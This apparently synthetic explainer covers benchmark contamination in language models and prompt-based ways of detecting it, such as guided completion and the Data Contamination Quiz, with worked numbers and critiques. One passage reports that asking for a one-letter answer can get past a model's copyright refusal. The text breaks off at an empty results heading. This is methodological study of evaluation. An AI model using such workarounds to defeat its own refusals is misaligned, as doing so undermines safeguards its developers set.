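# Detecting benchmark contamination by prompting, and how its effect differs between tasks

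## What benchmark contamination is and what forms it takes

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items, usually questions with reference answers, that researchers use to compare language models. Benchmark contamination occurs when a model's training data contains test items, or altered copies of them, that give away correct answers. A benchmark score is supposed to measure how well a model handles new problems. If the model trained on the test items, some or all of a high score may reflect recall, and nobody can tell how much from the score alone.

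The standard precaution against this in machine learning is to divide a dataset into parts, called splits. Developers fit a model to the train split, use the validation split to choose between versions, and keep the test split for the final measurement. No item should appear in more than one split. This precaution works as long as developers choose everything the model learns from. But large language models start with pretraining, in which they learn to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing, much of it from the web. Many test splits are also on the web, along with their answers. In the system card (the technical report that accompanies a release) for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reports a score of 99.79% on the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a high-school competition, and adds that contamination may have inflated it.

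### How test items reach the training data

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, built a search index over 46 terabytes of web text, searched it for items from 24 benchmarks, and traced some of the matches to their source. Some benchmarks were drawn from the web, such as SWE-bench, a set of bug-fixing tasks from public code repositories. Questions from GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, appeared because online quizzes and newer benchmarks reuse items from older benchmarks. Blogs and papers also quote items as examples, and sometimes a question happens to match text that was already online.

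Benchmark problems can also enter training data by routes other than a web crawl. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a developer's report on a family of open models, lists synthetic training data built from benchmark problems and public datasets that include evaluation splits. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) adds that developers may include benchmark data deliberately to rank higher on a leaderboard. Keeping a benchmark behind a login helps only partly, because its items can still arrive through aggregated datasets or through training on another model's output (*LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant*, 2026).

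A new benchmark can start clean and become contaminated later. Xu and colleagues found no close matches for GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions, in the two older corpora they searched, which end in 2020 and 2022. In two web crawls from early 2025, they found four of its questions in one and nine in the other.

### Exposure, memorisation and score effect

Exposure means that a benchmark item was in a model's training data. Memorisation means that the model can reproduce or recognise the item. The score effect is the difference between the model's score and the score it would have had without the exposure. A model can be exposed to an item without memorising it, and can memorise an item without any effect on its score, though people often treat all three as one thing.

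Exposure without memorisation is easy to find where the training data are public. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open model, for items from ZebraLogic, a benchmark of 1,000 logic-grid puzzles. The data for the last stage of training contained at least 49.5% of the test set word for word, with solutions. After that stage, the model solved 32.9% of the benchmark. Even if every puzzle it solved was leaked, it still failed on roughly 166 puzzles whose solutions were in its training data. That stage was reinforcement learning, which typically rewards a model for right answers and does not teach it to copy out solutions. This may be why the model memorised so little.

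A model can memorise a benchmark task without this affecting its score. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3 Flash, given only the identifier of one bug-fixing task, recited details of the task description and the human-written fix. The fix changes one symbol in the pattern that checks usernames, and the recited description already includes the new pattern. A competent coding model would very likely pass this task without having memorised it, in which case memorisation adds nothing to the score. Memorisation probably does decide the outcome of another task in the benchmark, whose hidden tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the task description does not explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled this parameter and roughly when it was added to the software.

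A score can also rise on items that the model never trained on. Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on half of a set of 250 murder mysteries from the benchmark MuSR, and its accuracy on the other half rose from 66.0% to 87.3%. Part of the gain presumably came from better technique, since the training copies included worked reasoning from a stronger model. But the model did not improve on a related mystery benchmark, which suggests that much of what it learned was specific to MuSR. This evidence is weak, because the model scored near chance on the related benchmark throughout.

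### Why outsiders test by prompting

Someone who has the training corpus can search it for benchmark text, usually by looking for shared n-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive words or tokens (the word fragments that a model processes). *A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models* (Ravaut, Ding and colleagues, 2024) lists the rules that developers have used: a shared run of 13 words for GPT-3, 50 characters for GPT-4, and eight tokens for Llama 3. Contamination rates from different rules are not comparable.

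Xu and colleagues use a graded version. They take 50-character strings from the test item, starting a new one at each word, and compute

η = (strings that occur somewhere in the corpus) / (all strings taken from the item).

An item counts as clean if η, the share of its strings that occur in the corpus, is below 20%, dirty if η is 80% or more, and suspicious if η is in between. For example, an item with 34 of its 40 strings in the corpus has an η of 85% and is dirty. When samples from three benchmarks were checked against one large pretraining corpus, 27.7% of items were dirty for MMLU, a widely used exam-style benchmark, 40.1% for SQuAD, which tests reading comprehension, and 0% for HellaSwag, which tests common sense.

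Such searches match wording, so they miss reworded copies. *K2-Horizon* acknowledges this limitation in its own scan, which looks for matching runs of eight tokens. Spiesberger and colleagues collected training documents that match a test item in substance, then ran published decontamination filters over them. The best single filter removed 6.5% of the matches for CodeForces, a set of competition programming problems. All the filters together removed 10.9% of the CodeForces matches and 0.57% of those for MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. The matches include not only paraphrases but also training problems that are more general than the test item or that supply its key idea, so these figures do not show how often the filters miss light rewording. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) notes that finding an item in the corpus does not by itself prove that it affected the model's answer.

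Most outsiders cannot search a model's training data for benchmark text. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 describes the training data as a proprietary mix of public web information, public and private datasets, and synthetic data, which is about as much as developers of closed models usually disclose. Outsiders therefore have to test the model itself, often with access only to the text it returns. Methods that need no corpus therefore "carry the field", in the words of *Excess Separability* (2026), and prompting is the most accessible of them. If a model reproduces a long, arbitrary passage from a benchmark that it could not plausibly have guessed, the passage was probably in its training data. The tester observes memorisation and infers exposure from it, but the prompt does not measure how exposure affected the model's score.

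### The forms that leaked data take

*A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (Palavalli, Bertsch and Gormley, 2024) defines contamination broadly. Under its definition, training data are contaminated if they leak any information that points towards the correct label (the reference answer) of at least one test item. If the test set is D = {(x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ)}, where x is an input and y is its answer, then the leaked part of the training data is f(D). Here f represents any changes made to the test set before it entered the training data, and it may combine several changes applied in sequence.

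Contamination is verbatim if f changes nothing and the full test set leaks as it is. Some changes act on the set as a whole and leave each item intact. *Selection* leaks only a subset of D, for instance because cleaning removed only some of the documents that held the test data. *Distribution* scatters the items among unrelated documents.

Other changes apply a function h to each item, which gives f(D) = {h(x₁, y₁), …, h(xₙ, yₙ)}. *Masking* removes part of the item. In the extreme case, it leaves only the answer (h(x, y) = y). *Noising* changes the item's surface form, for example by paraphrasing it, reversing the order, or replacing the reference answer with a machine-written one. *Augmenting* adds text, relevant or not. A website that rewords half of a benchmark's questions and posts each with its answer on a separate page would combine selection, noising and distribution.

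Palavalli and colleagues illustrate the forms of contamination with an item from SAMSum, a dataset of short chat conversations with human-written summaries. Anita writes that she is at the station in Bologna, Jenny asks if there have been any problems, Anita says that everything is going smoothly, and Tomy approves. The reference summary is "Anita is at Bologna station." They give no augmented version of this item, so the last row below uses their SQuAD example, a question about the name of Beyoncé's fan base.

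| Form | What the training data contain |
|---|---|
| Verbatim | The conversation, then the reference summary |
| Distributed | The same unchanged item, with unrelated web text between it and other items |
| Masked | The reference summary alone |
| Noised | The conversation, then a longer summary by the model GPT-3.5 |
| Reformatted | The reference summary first, then the conversation |
| Augmented (SQuAD) | The source passage with an extra sentence about what the fans do, then the question and answer |

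Reformatting can count as either noising or augmenting in this scheme. Reversing the order of a SAMSum item is noising, but Palavalli and colleagues add three wrong answer options when they reformat the SQuAD question, which is augmenting. In their training experiments with these forms on summarisation and question answering, the same form had different effects on different tasks.

The form of contamination also determines what a search can catch. Palavalli and colleagues say that existing decontamination methods generally miss noised copies. The Anita example is easier to catch, because GPT-3.5 rewrote only the summary and left the conversation intact. The conversation is long enough for a 13-word match, so a search that covers whole items would flag the copy, but one that covers only summaries would not. The masked copy is five words and 28 characters long, so neither a 13-word rule nor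 a 50-character rule can match it. Many tests that work without the corpus can also miss altered or partial copies, because they assume that the test set leaked unmodified and in one piece.

### Leaked questions without answers

Researchers disagree about whether a test question that leaks without its answer counts as contamination. Palavalli and colleagues class it instead as transductive learning, an established practice in which a model trains on the unlabelled inputs of the test set. They accept that this probably raises scores, much as training on other text from the same domain would. They do count it as contamination when the task has no separate answer, such as measuring how well a model predicts a set of sentences.

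Other papers count a test item as contaminated even if only its input, without the answer, appears in the training data. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) follows earlier work in separating "input contamination" from "input-and-label contamination", and treats both as contamination. In practice, n-gram rules also tend to count matches on the input alone. The rule for Llama 2, as *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models* (2024) describes it, marks as contaminated every token of a test item that lies in a matching run of more than ten tokens, whether or not the answer is nearby.

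Contamination rates depend on whether the definition requires the answer to appear along with the question. Among the items Xu and colleagues flagged, 10.9% of those in the large pretraining corpus had the question but no corresponding answer, as did 30.2% of those in a raw web crawl from January 2025. The narrower definition, which requires the answer, would exclude these items. It is more useful for explaining scores, because a model cannot recall an answer that was never in its data. But leaked questions are still a form of exposure, and a prompt test that asks a model to finish a question will detect them too.

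The damage also depends on which split leaked. *NLP Evaluation in trouble* (2023) holds that leaked test answers invalidate an experiment completely. Leaked train or validation answers do less damage. Researchers can still compare the model with others developed on those splits, but they can no longer claim that it did the task with no examples or only a few.

### Exact match and ROUGE-L

Two scores recur in this research, both for grading a model's answers and for checking whether its output reproduces a benchmark item. Exact match counts an output only if it equals the reference text after normalisation, which usually means ignoring capitals and punctuation. In the SQuAD example, the reference answer "The Bey Hive" and the noised answer "Bey Hive" match only if normalisation also drops articles.

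ROUGE-L gives partial credit for overlap between two texts, on a scale from 0 to 1 (many papers multiply it by 100). It uses their longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of words that appears in both in the same order, with gaps allowed. If that series has L words and the texts have m and n words, precision is L/m, recall is L/n, and the score is usually their harmonic mean, 2L/(m + n).

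The noised summary of Anita's chat has 19 words. It begins "Anita confirms her location at the Bologna station to Jenny and Tomy" and then says that everything is running smoothly. The reference summary has five words. The two share *Anita*, *at*, *Bologna* and *station* in order, so L = 4 and ROUGE-L is 8/24, or 0.33. Exact match is 0. A model that had memorised the longer summary and reproduced it exactly at test time would therefore get only a third of the maximum ROUGE-L score on this item, even though nothing is wrong with that summary.

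## Asking a model to complete an item from a named dataset

The most direct prompt test asks a model for a benchmark by name. In *Did ChatGPT cheat on your test?*, Sainz, Campos and colleagues (2023) tried this on ChatGPT about six months after its release. Their prompt specified a dataset, a split and a format, and asked for the first instances. They began with CoNLL-03, a dataset for named entity recognition (marking the people, places and organisations in a text). ChatGPT reproduced the first training item exactly: the headline "EU rejects German call to boycott British lamb", the reporter's name, the place and date, and the correct label for each name.

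ChatGPT also produced items from the validation and test splits, including human annotators' mistakes, such as labelling China as a person. These mistakes are good evidence of exposure, because a model that was good at the task but had not seen the dataset would have labelled China as a place. By then, at least three papers had used this dataset to measure how well ChatGPT or Codex, another OpenAI model, recognised names with few or no examples.

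ChatGPT also gave accurate items for SQuAD 2.0 and for MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another. The result for ACE05, another dataset for extracting information from text, was harder to interpret because ChatGPT produced the right format and plausible document identifiers, but the item did not exist. Sainz and colleagues therefore called a model contaminated if it generated real items with their labels, suspicious if it generated only characteristic features such as the format or identifiers, and clean if it generated nothing that reflected the dataset. They argue that even a suspicious result shows that the model saw the dataset. This is doubtful, since papers, documentation and code also describe a dataset's format, and a model could learn it from them without seeing any of the items.

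Asking for the *first* items can also mislead, because a model may have seen only those. Sainz and colleagues searched ROOTS, the public corpus used to train the BLOOM models, and found only the first sentence of CoNLL-03 with its annotations. A model trained on that corpus might recite this sentence and appear to know the rest of the dataset, which it had never seen. *NLP Evaluation in trouble*, by the same group, leaves unclear outputs to a human auditor. It also proposes a more systematic measure, in which the model is given several consecutive items from the dataset and checked on whether it generates the next one. The degree of contamination is then the share of items that the model can generate.

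A failure to produce items is also ambiguous, because the model may still have memorised the dataset. In *Time Travel in LLMs*, Golchin and Surdeanu (2023) suggest that the name of a dataset and split may give the model too little to work from, or that safety filters may stop it from reproducing copyrighted text. When they tried the method on GPT-4 with 14 splits, every result was "suspicious".

### The guided and general instructions

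Golchin and Surdeanu (ICLR 2024) kept the dataset's name in the prompt but added the beginning of a real item. They drew ten items at random from each split and asked the model to complete each one.

Where an item is cut depends on the dataset. If the item is a pair of sentences, the model receives the first and has to write the second. If it is a passage of several sentences, the cut falls at the end of one of them, and if it is a single sentence, the model receives an opening fragment of random length. For summarisation datasets, the model receives the beginning of the summary but not the document. The prompt also includes the item's label if it has one.

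The beginning of each item goes into two prompts. The *guided instruction* names the dataset and split and asks for the rest of the item exactly as it appears there. The *general instruction* asks for a suitable continuation without naming either. If the model has memorised the item, naming them should help it reproduce the original wording.

Their main example comes from WNLI, a dataset that tests whether a model can tell what a pronoun refers to. Each item has two sentences or short passages and a label for whether the second follows from the first. The example is from the validation split. Its first part is "The dog chased the cat, which ran up a tree", followed by "It waited at the top." The label is "entailment", meaning the second part follows from the first.

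| | Guided instruction | General instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Source named in the prompt | The validation split of WNLI | None |
| Request | The second sentence, which "must exactly match the instance in the dataset" | A second sentence that fits the label |
| GPT-4's completion | "The cat waited at the top." | "The cat was at the top of the tree", then a phrase about the dog chasing it |
| Result | Exact match | No match |

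The general completion still overlaps with the reference. It has 15 words, the reference has six, and they share five in the same order (*the*, *cat*, *at*, *the*, *top*), so its ROUGE-L score is 10/21, or 0.48, compared with 1 for the guided completion.

Golchin and Surdeanu include the label because they think it reduces false positives. When they gave GPT-4 the same guided prompt with the label "not entailment", it wrote "The dog waited at the top." That sentence differs from the reference by one word and has a ROUGE-L of 0.83, although it gives the pronoun a different referent.

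The cat example is weaker evidence of memorisation than it looks. The second sentence of a WNLI item typically repeats part of the first with a noun in place of the pronoun. A model that has learned this pattern could write "The cat waited at the top" without having seen the item, and it would switch to the dog when the label changed, as GPT-4 did. In that case the name "WNLI" would help by indicating what kind of sentence to write.

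Longer completions are much harder to explain as guesses. Golchin and Surdeanu took an item from AG News, a set of news articles sorted by topic, and cut it off partway through a sentence about oil prices and the economy. GPT-4 supplied the remaining 22 words exactly, including the closing phrase "during the depth of the summer doldrums". It also reproduced the last 90 or so words of a review from IMDB, a set of film and television reviews.

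Even these completions are better evidence that the model saw the text than that it saw the answer. In AG News and IMDB, the answer is the label, which the prompt already contains. The model might have learned the AG News passage from a news site, without the label. *Data Contamination Quiz* (Golchin and Surdeanu, 2023) uses the narrower definition of contamination, which requires the exact label as well as the item. A completion test that supplies the label cannot establish this directly. Summarisation datasets avoid this problem because the summary the model completes is the reference answer.

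### Two rules for flagging a split

Golchin and Surdeanu propose two ways to decide from ten items whether a whole split leaked. Algorithm 1 scores the guided and general completions against the reference text and flags the split if the guided completions score significantly higher on average. They tried it with ROUGE-L and BLEURT, a learned measure of similarity in meaning and of fluency.

With only ten items, one average can exceed another by luck. Algorithm 1 therefore uses a bootstrap test, which estimates how much a result depends on which items happened to be in the sample. In the usual version for paired scores, it works as follows:

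1. For each item, subtract the general score from the guided score to get a difference, dᵢ.
2. Draw ten of these differences at random with replacement, so that some items appear more than once and others not at all.
3. Compute the average of the ten.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, and find the share of averages that are zero or lower.

This share serves as the p-value. Golchin and Surdeanu used 10,000 resamples and flagged a split if p was 0.05 or less.

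The test is more sensitive to a small gain on every item than to an exact copy of one. Suppose naming the dataset turns one completion from a complete miss into a perfect copy and makes no difference to the other nine. A resample leaves out that item with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, and its average gain is then zero. So p is about 0.35, and Algorithm 1 does not flag the split. Now suppose naming the dataset raises every score by 0.03. Every resample then has a positive average gain, so p is 0 and Algorithm 1 flags the split, although the model may not have recited anything.

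Algorithm 2 checks directly whether the model reproduces the reference text, using only the guided completions. GPT-4 compares each completion with the reference and decides whether it is an exact or near-exact match. The split counts as contaminated if the ten completions include at least one exact match or at least two near-exact matches. Golchin and Surdeanu chose this threshold by intuition and then tried to validate it by experiment.

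GPT-4's instructions include four examples that human judges had already labelled, one as an exact match, three as near-exact matches and none as a non-match. The standard for a near-exact match is fairly loose. One example pairs the reference "Microsoft's Hotmail has raised its storage capacity to 250MB" with a completion saying that Microsoft has increased the storage capacity of its Hotmail e-mail service to 250MB, which gives a ROUGE-L of only about 0.5.

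A sample of ten items can miss a leak or flag a clean split. If a model can recite 5% of a split exactly, ten random items will include at least one of these only about 40% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰), so the exact-match rule will usually miss the leak. If a model has never seen a split but can produce near-exact matches for 10% of its items because their endings are predictable, ten random items will yield two or more such matches about 26% of the time, and Algorithm 2 will wrongly flag the split.

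### Results for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 in 2023

Golchin and Surdeanu tested the June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, both since superseded. They used seven datasets: IMDB and Yelp (reviews); AG News; SAMSum and XSum (summaries); and WNLI and RTE (whether one text follows from another). They tested the train and test splits of each dataset, except for WNLI and RTE, where they used the validation split instead of the test split because the test labels were not public. This gave 28 settings, one for each combination of model, dataset and split.

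Two human experts also read the completions, classified the matches, and flagged splits using the same thresholds as Algorithm 2. The table shows how many splits each method flagged, out of 14 per model, and how often its results agreed with the experts'.

| Method | GPT-4: flagged | GPT-4: agreement | GPT-3.5: flagged | GPT-3.5: agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human judges | 7 | – | 1 | – |
| Algorithm 1 with BLEURT | 6 | 11/14 | 4 | 9/14 |
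| Algorithm 1 with ROUGE-L | 8 | 13/14 | 6 | 7/14 |
| Algorithm 2 | 7 | 14/14 | 0 | 13/14 |

If "suspicious" counts as no verdict, Sainz and colleagues' method agreed with the judges on 11 of the 14 GPT-3.5 splits and none of the GPT-4 splits.

For GPT-4, Algorithm 2 agreed with the judges on all 14 splits. Both flagged the same seven: both splits of AG News and WNLI, the train splits of IMDB and RTE, and the test split of XSum. A method that always gave the same verdict would have agreed with the judges on only seven splits, so the perfect agreement is evidence that Algorithm 2 reproduces their verdicts well.

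The 13 out of 14 for GPT-3.5 is much less impressive, because a method that called every split clean would have scored the same. The judges flagged only the XSum test split, and Algorithm 2 flagged none. Algorithm 1 with ROUGE-L did worse, flagging six splits that the judges considered clean and missing the one that they flagged.

A few individual splits show how the two algorithms come apart. The two middle columns give the average ROUGE-L for ten items.

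| Model and split | General | Guided | p | Algorithm 1 (ROUGE-L) | Human judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, WNLI validation | 0.36 | 0.63 | 0.003 | Flagged | Flagged |
| GPT-4, XSum train | 0.18 | 0.38 | <0.001 | Flagged | Clean |
| GPT-4, XSum test | 0.23 | 0.38 | <0.001 | Flagged | Flagged |
| GPT-3.5, Yelp train | 0.13 | 0.16 | <0.001 | Flagged | Clean |
| GPT-3.5, XSum test | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.152 | Clean | Flagged |

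On the WNLI validation split, the guided instruction raised the average from 0.36 to 0.63, and at least one completion was an exact match, so both algorithms flagged the split. On the XSum train split, the average rose from 0.18 to 0.38, a statistically significant increase. But the judges found no exact match and fewer than two near-exact ones, so they considered the split clean, and Algorithm 2 did too. GPT-4's guided completions for the XSum test split also averaged 0.38, but they included an exact match.

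GPT-4 could have produced the XSum train result without having seen the items. XSum consists of one-sentence summaries of BBC articles, and its name may lead a model to write in that style, which would produce more of the same words as the originals. The Yelp result is even weaker evidence. The average rose by only 0.03 and the completions still had little in common with the originals, but Algorithm 1 flagged the split because the rise was consistent.

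### Deliberate contamination and the GSM8K check

To check that exposure leads to exact matches, Golchin and Surdeanu deliberately contaminated GPT-3.5 using OpenAI's fine-tuning service. They trained three versions, each on 100 random items from the train split of AG News, RTE or XSum. The human judges had found no sign of these splits in the original model. Each training text named the item's dataset and split, then gave the whole item.

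When prompted with the guided instruction, all three versions reproduced at least one of their training items word for word. The first sentence of one RTE item says that twelve of Jupiter's moons were probably captured rather than formed in orbit around the planet. The original GPT-3.5 completed the item with a long restatement of this sentence, while the contaminated version wrote the reference text, "Jupiter has twelve moons".

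Golchin and Surdeanu's experiment supports the claim that contamination can produce exact matches, but not their conclusion that a single exact match is an "undeniable indicator" of contamination. They did not run the same test on items that the model had certainly not seen, so they could not tell how often exact matches occur without contamination. The conditions were also unusually favourable to the test, because the model saw the items in a small batch at the end of its training, and the training texts named the dataset and split, as the guided instruction does.

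Golchin and Surdeanu also tested GPT-4 on the train split of GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) states that the company added data from this split to improve the model's mathematical reasoning, which is outside evidence of exposure. One problem asks how long someone who writes 20 pages a day will take to write three "books that are 400 pages each". They cut the problem just before the word "books", and GPT-4 continued with "books of 400 pages each?" The number 400 was not in the prompt, so this probably reflects some recall, although 400 pages is also an ordinary length for a book.

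GPT-4 produced at least two near-exact matches for GSM8K, which Golchin and Surdeanu take as support for their threshold of two. This is the paper's only comparison of a flag on an unmodified model with information from the developer, and the flag was correct. But one contaminated split cannot show how often clean splits would also reach the threshold. OpenAI also held back part of the GSM8K training data from GPT-4's training, so the check cannot confirm that GPT-4 had seen the particular problems it completed.

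### What the accuracy figures measure

The abstract of *Time Travel in LLMs* reports that the best method detects contamination with 92% to 100% accuracy, judged against human experts. These percentages are Algorithm 2's scores of 13 out of 14 and 14 out of 14. The experts could not see OpenAI's training data. They read the same completions as GPT-4 and applied the same thresholds, and GPT-4's instructions included some of the experts' verdicts as examples. The accuracy therefore measures how well GPT-4 reproduces the two experts' judgement of whether texts match, not how often a flagged split was in the training data. If GPT-4 and the experts both mistook a predictable completion for a memorised one, the error would not lower the accuracy.

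A model could easily match an RTE item without having seen the dataset. In one item from the train split, the first sentence says that Nicolas Cage's new son and Superman were both named Kal-el. The second, labeled as following from the first, is "Nicolas Cage's son is called Kal-el." GPT-4 wrote "Nicolas Cage's new son is named Kal-el", which the experts counted as a near-exact match. But the prompt already contains the fact and asks for a sentence that follows from it, so a model that had never seen RTE could have written the same thing. The judges flagged this split for GPT-4 based only on near-exact matches. Anand (2026) found in *How Much Is Left Matters* that models can sometimes complete even recent competition problems correctly when little of the text remains to be completed.

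It is also uncertain whether ten items can show that a whole split leaked. Golchin and Surdeanu reason that if a small random sample contains a memorised item, much more of the split probably leaked. This is reasonable when a model recites several items. A single match is weaker evidence, because individual items also circulate in papers and blogs, and it proves at most that one item leaked. The method also flags a split in the same way whether the model has seen 1% of it or all of it.

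Despite these limits, *Add reports from Time Travel In LLMs paper*, a submission to a public database of contamination cases, treats the flags as records of contamination in the models concerned. Its example is the WNLI cat item.

### Other differences between the two prompts

A separate problem with Algorithm 1 is that its guided and general instructions differ in more than the name of the dataset and split. Golchin and Surdeanu argue that this name is the only difference, and that only contamination can therefore explain a higher score for the guided instruction. But for WNLI and RTE, the guided instruction also requires an exact match with the original, while the general instruction asks for a sentence with the right logical relationship to the first. For AG News and the review datasets, the guided instruction tells the model to rely only on the item's original form, while the general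 instruction asks only for a second piece that fits with the first.

These differences could affect the score of a model that has memorised nothing. Asking for an exact match may produce a shorter, more literal completion, and ROUGE-L penalises extra words. In the cat example, the general completion contained five of the reference's six words in the right order but scored only about half the maximum, mostly because it was 15 words long. A better comparison would change only the name between the two prompts, for instance to that of a different dataset.

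*PaCoST* (Zhang, Lin and Wan, 2024) makes the same criticism and reports that the comparison gave significant results even for two models released before the test questions were published. Algorithm 2 avoids this problem because it ignores the general completions, but it has no baseline to show whether the model would have produced the same text without the dataset's name.

### Exposure that the test misses

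A split can pass the test and still be contaminated. The guided instruction works best if the model learned to associate the items with their dataset's name. Fu, Uzuner and colleagues (2024), in *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?*, point out that tests of this kind can miss contamination if training did not preserve this link. For example, a web page might quote a benchmark question without naming its source, or a developer might remove dataset names while cleaning the data. Golchin and Surdeanu's deliberate contamination could not reveal this weakness because every training text included the dataset's name.

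Fu and colleagues also cite earlier findings that models usually need repeated exposure to memorise a text word for word, and that larger models memorise more. Golchin and Surdeanu conclude that, of the 14 splits, GPT-3.5 had been exposed only to the XSum test split. Given these findings, though, it may have trained on many of the same datasets as GPT-4 and memorised less of them.

The test can also miss altered copies, because the guided instruction asks for the item's original wording. *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers* (2024) adapted the method to multiple-choice questions by hiding one answer option, but the adapted version could not distinguish contaminated models from the others.

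Developers can change how a model responds to completion prompts without changing what it has memorised. Golchin and Surdeanu (2025), in *Data Contamination Quiz*, report that newer versions of models resist recent detection methods. Their quiz asks the model to pick the original item from a list that also contains reworded versions, so it only has to answer with a single letter. The quiz detected more contamination than guided completion did.

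## Asking a model to recognise or fill in an item

To recite a benchmark item, a model has to produce every word in order, and one different word early on can lead the rest of the text away from the original. Recognising the item only requires picking the original wording over the alternatives, so a model may recognise an item that it can't recite.

*DE-COP* (Duarte, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) tested ChatGPT and Claude 2.1 on books, mostly bestsellers, that the models had probably seen in training. Given the opening of a passage, the models closely reproduced the rest in about 1% to 8% of cases. ChatGPT correctly filled in a hidden name or noun in 31% of cases and Claude in 39%. They picked the original passage over three paraphrases in 72% and 73% of cases, respectively. These percentages are not directly comparable, because random guessing picks the original a quarter of the time and context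 can give away a name. *DE-COP* therefore compares a model's result on each book with its results on books published in 2023 or later, which the model cannot have seen.

Asking for a one-letter answer can also get past safety filters. Golchin and Surdeanu gave two 2023 versions of GPT-4 the beginning of an IMDB review of the cartoon *Bromwell High*. The June version reproduced the rest exactly, while the November version refused on copyright grounds. When a quiz showed the whole review alongside three reworded copies, both versions picked the original.

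### How the Data Contamination Quiz works

That quiz is the Data Contamination Quiz, which Golchin and Surdeanu published in 2023 and revised in 2025. It usually tests 100 items from a split. GPT-4 first writes four new versions of each item, replacing words with synonyms but keeping the meaning and sentence structure. In one version of an XSum item, for example, GPT-4 changed "investing £35m in opening three new hotels and revamping two others" to "spending £35m to open three new hotels and renovate two others".

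The quiz prompt names the dataset and split, and the model must pick the option that is the exact original. Options A to D contain texts, and option E is "None of the provided options", which the model should choose if it cannot identify the original. If the item has a label, every option includes the correct label, so the quiz, like guided completion, cannot show whether the model was also trained on the answer.

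Models tend to favour some letters over others whatever the options contain. If the original always stood in a favoured position, a model could score well without recognising anything. Golchin and Surdeanu handle this in four steps:

1. The model takes a *Bias Detector Quiz*, in which A to D are all reworded versions and the original is absent. The right answer is always E.
2. Any position from A to D that the model chooses on fewer than a fifth of the questions counts as non-preferred.
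3. The model takes a *Bias Compensator Quiz* for each non-preferred position. In each one, the original replaces the reworded version in that position on every question.
4. The highest share of originals that the model picks in any of these quizzes is the maximum estimate of contamination. A correction for chance then gives the minimum.

The table shows GPT-4's choices on 100 items from the AG News train split.

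| Text in position B | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded version (Bias Detector Quiz) | 29 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 71 |
| A different reworded version | 28 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 72 |
| Original item | 6 | 88 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

When the original was absent, GPT-4 chose A 29 times and never chose B, C or D. B, C and D are therefore non-preferred positions, and A would have been a poor place for the original. Putting a new reworded version in position B changed almost nothing. GPT-4 chose the original 88 times when it was in position B, 80 times in C and 75 times in D, so the maximum estimate is 88%.

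Golchin and Surdeanu take the highest of the three results because, if the model avoids a position, the result for that position may understate how much it recognises. But with 100 questions, a score near 80% has a standard error of about four points, so the highest of several scores will tend to be slightly too high by chance.

### The correction for chance

The minimum estimate uses Cohen's kappa, a standard correction for chance agreement:

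κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of originals that the model picked in its best position, and p_e is how often it chose that same position in the Bias Detector Quiz. To derive the formula, suppose the model recognises a share κ of the items and, on the rest, chooses that position at its usual rate, p_e. Then p_o = κ + (1 − κ)p_e, which we solve for κ.

In one test of GPT-3.5, p_o was 87% and p_e was 8%, so the minimum is (0.87 − 0.08)/(1 − 0.08) = 85.87%, as the paper reports. The paper's separate list of position biases gives lower values of p_e for this model and dataset, but they would raise the minimum by only about a point. For AG News, p_e is zero, so the minimum and maximum are both 88%.

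The correction removes only the effect of position. It assumes that a model is no more likely to choose an original that was not in its training data than a reworded version in the same position.

### Planted items in GPT-3.5 and Llama 2

To test whether the estimates track real exposure, Golchin and Surdeanu trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on 1,000 items from each of two datasets, using a separate copy of the model for each dataset. MeetingBank contains meeting summaries, and AuTexTification contains texts for testing whether a system can tell machine writing from human writing. Both came out in 2023, after the original models' training data ended. The researchers then gave each trained model the quiz on 100 items, when all, half or none of those items had been used to train it. The table gives the minimum and maximum estimates.

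| Model and dataset | 100% exposed | 50% exposed | 0% exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, MeetingBank | 85.87–87% | 46.31–49% | 0–3% |
| GPT-3.5, AuTexTification | 66.29–70% | 44.68–48% | 0–5% |
| Llama 2, MeetingBank | 84.21–85% | 45.83–48% | 0–2% |
| Llama 2, AuTexTification | 72.63–74% | 44.21–47% | 0–2% |

Golchin and Surdeanu ran guided completion for comparison. It found 0% or 1% contamination in every condition, even when the model had trained on all 100 items, so the quiz is far more sensitive.

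The estimates at 50% exposure look more accurate than they are, because the exposed items the model misses are partly offset by the unexposed items for which it picks the original. Both error counts can be calculated from the paper's recall figures (the share of exposed items for which the model picked the original). On MeetingBank, GPT-3.5 missed 6 of the 50 exposed items and picked the original for 5 of the 50 unexposed ones, which gives an estimate of 49%. On AuTexTification, it missed 15 exposed items and picked the original for 13 unexposed ones, which gives 48%.

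Across the four models, the false-alarm rate was between 10% and 26% in the half-exposed condition, but at most 5% in the 0% condition. This is odd, because the same trained models answered both sets of questions, and one question should not affect the answer to another. Golchin and Surdeanu do not explain the difference. In real use, a false-alarm rate of 26% would make a clean split look heavily contaminated.

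The paper also reports precision but doesn't define it. Precision normally means the share of flagged items that were exposed, and the figures for 50% exposure fit this definition. For GPT-3.5 on MeetingBank, for example, 44 out of 49 gives the reported 89.8%. At 100% exposure, every flagged item was exposed, so precision should be 100%, but the paper gives 87%, the same as recall. The precision figures for full exposure therefore contain no information about false alarms.

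### Results for GPT-4

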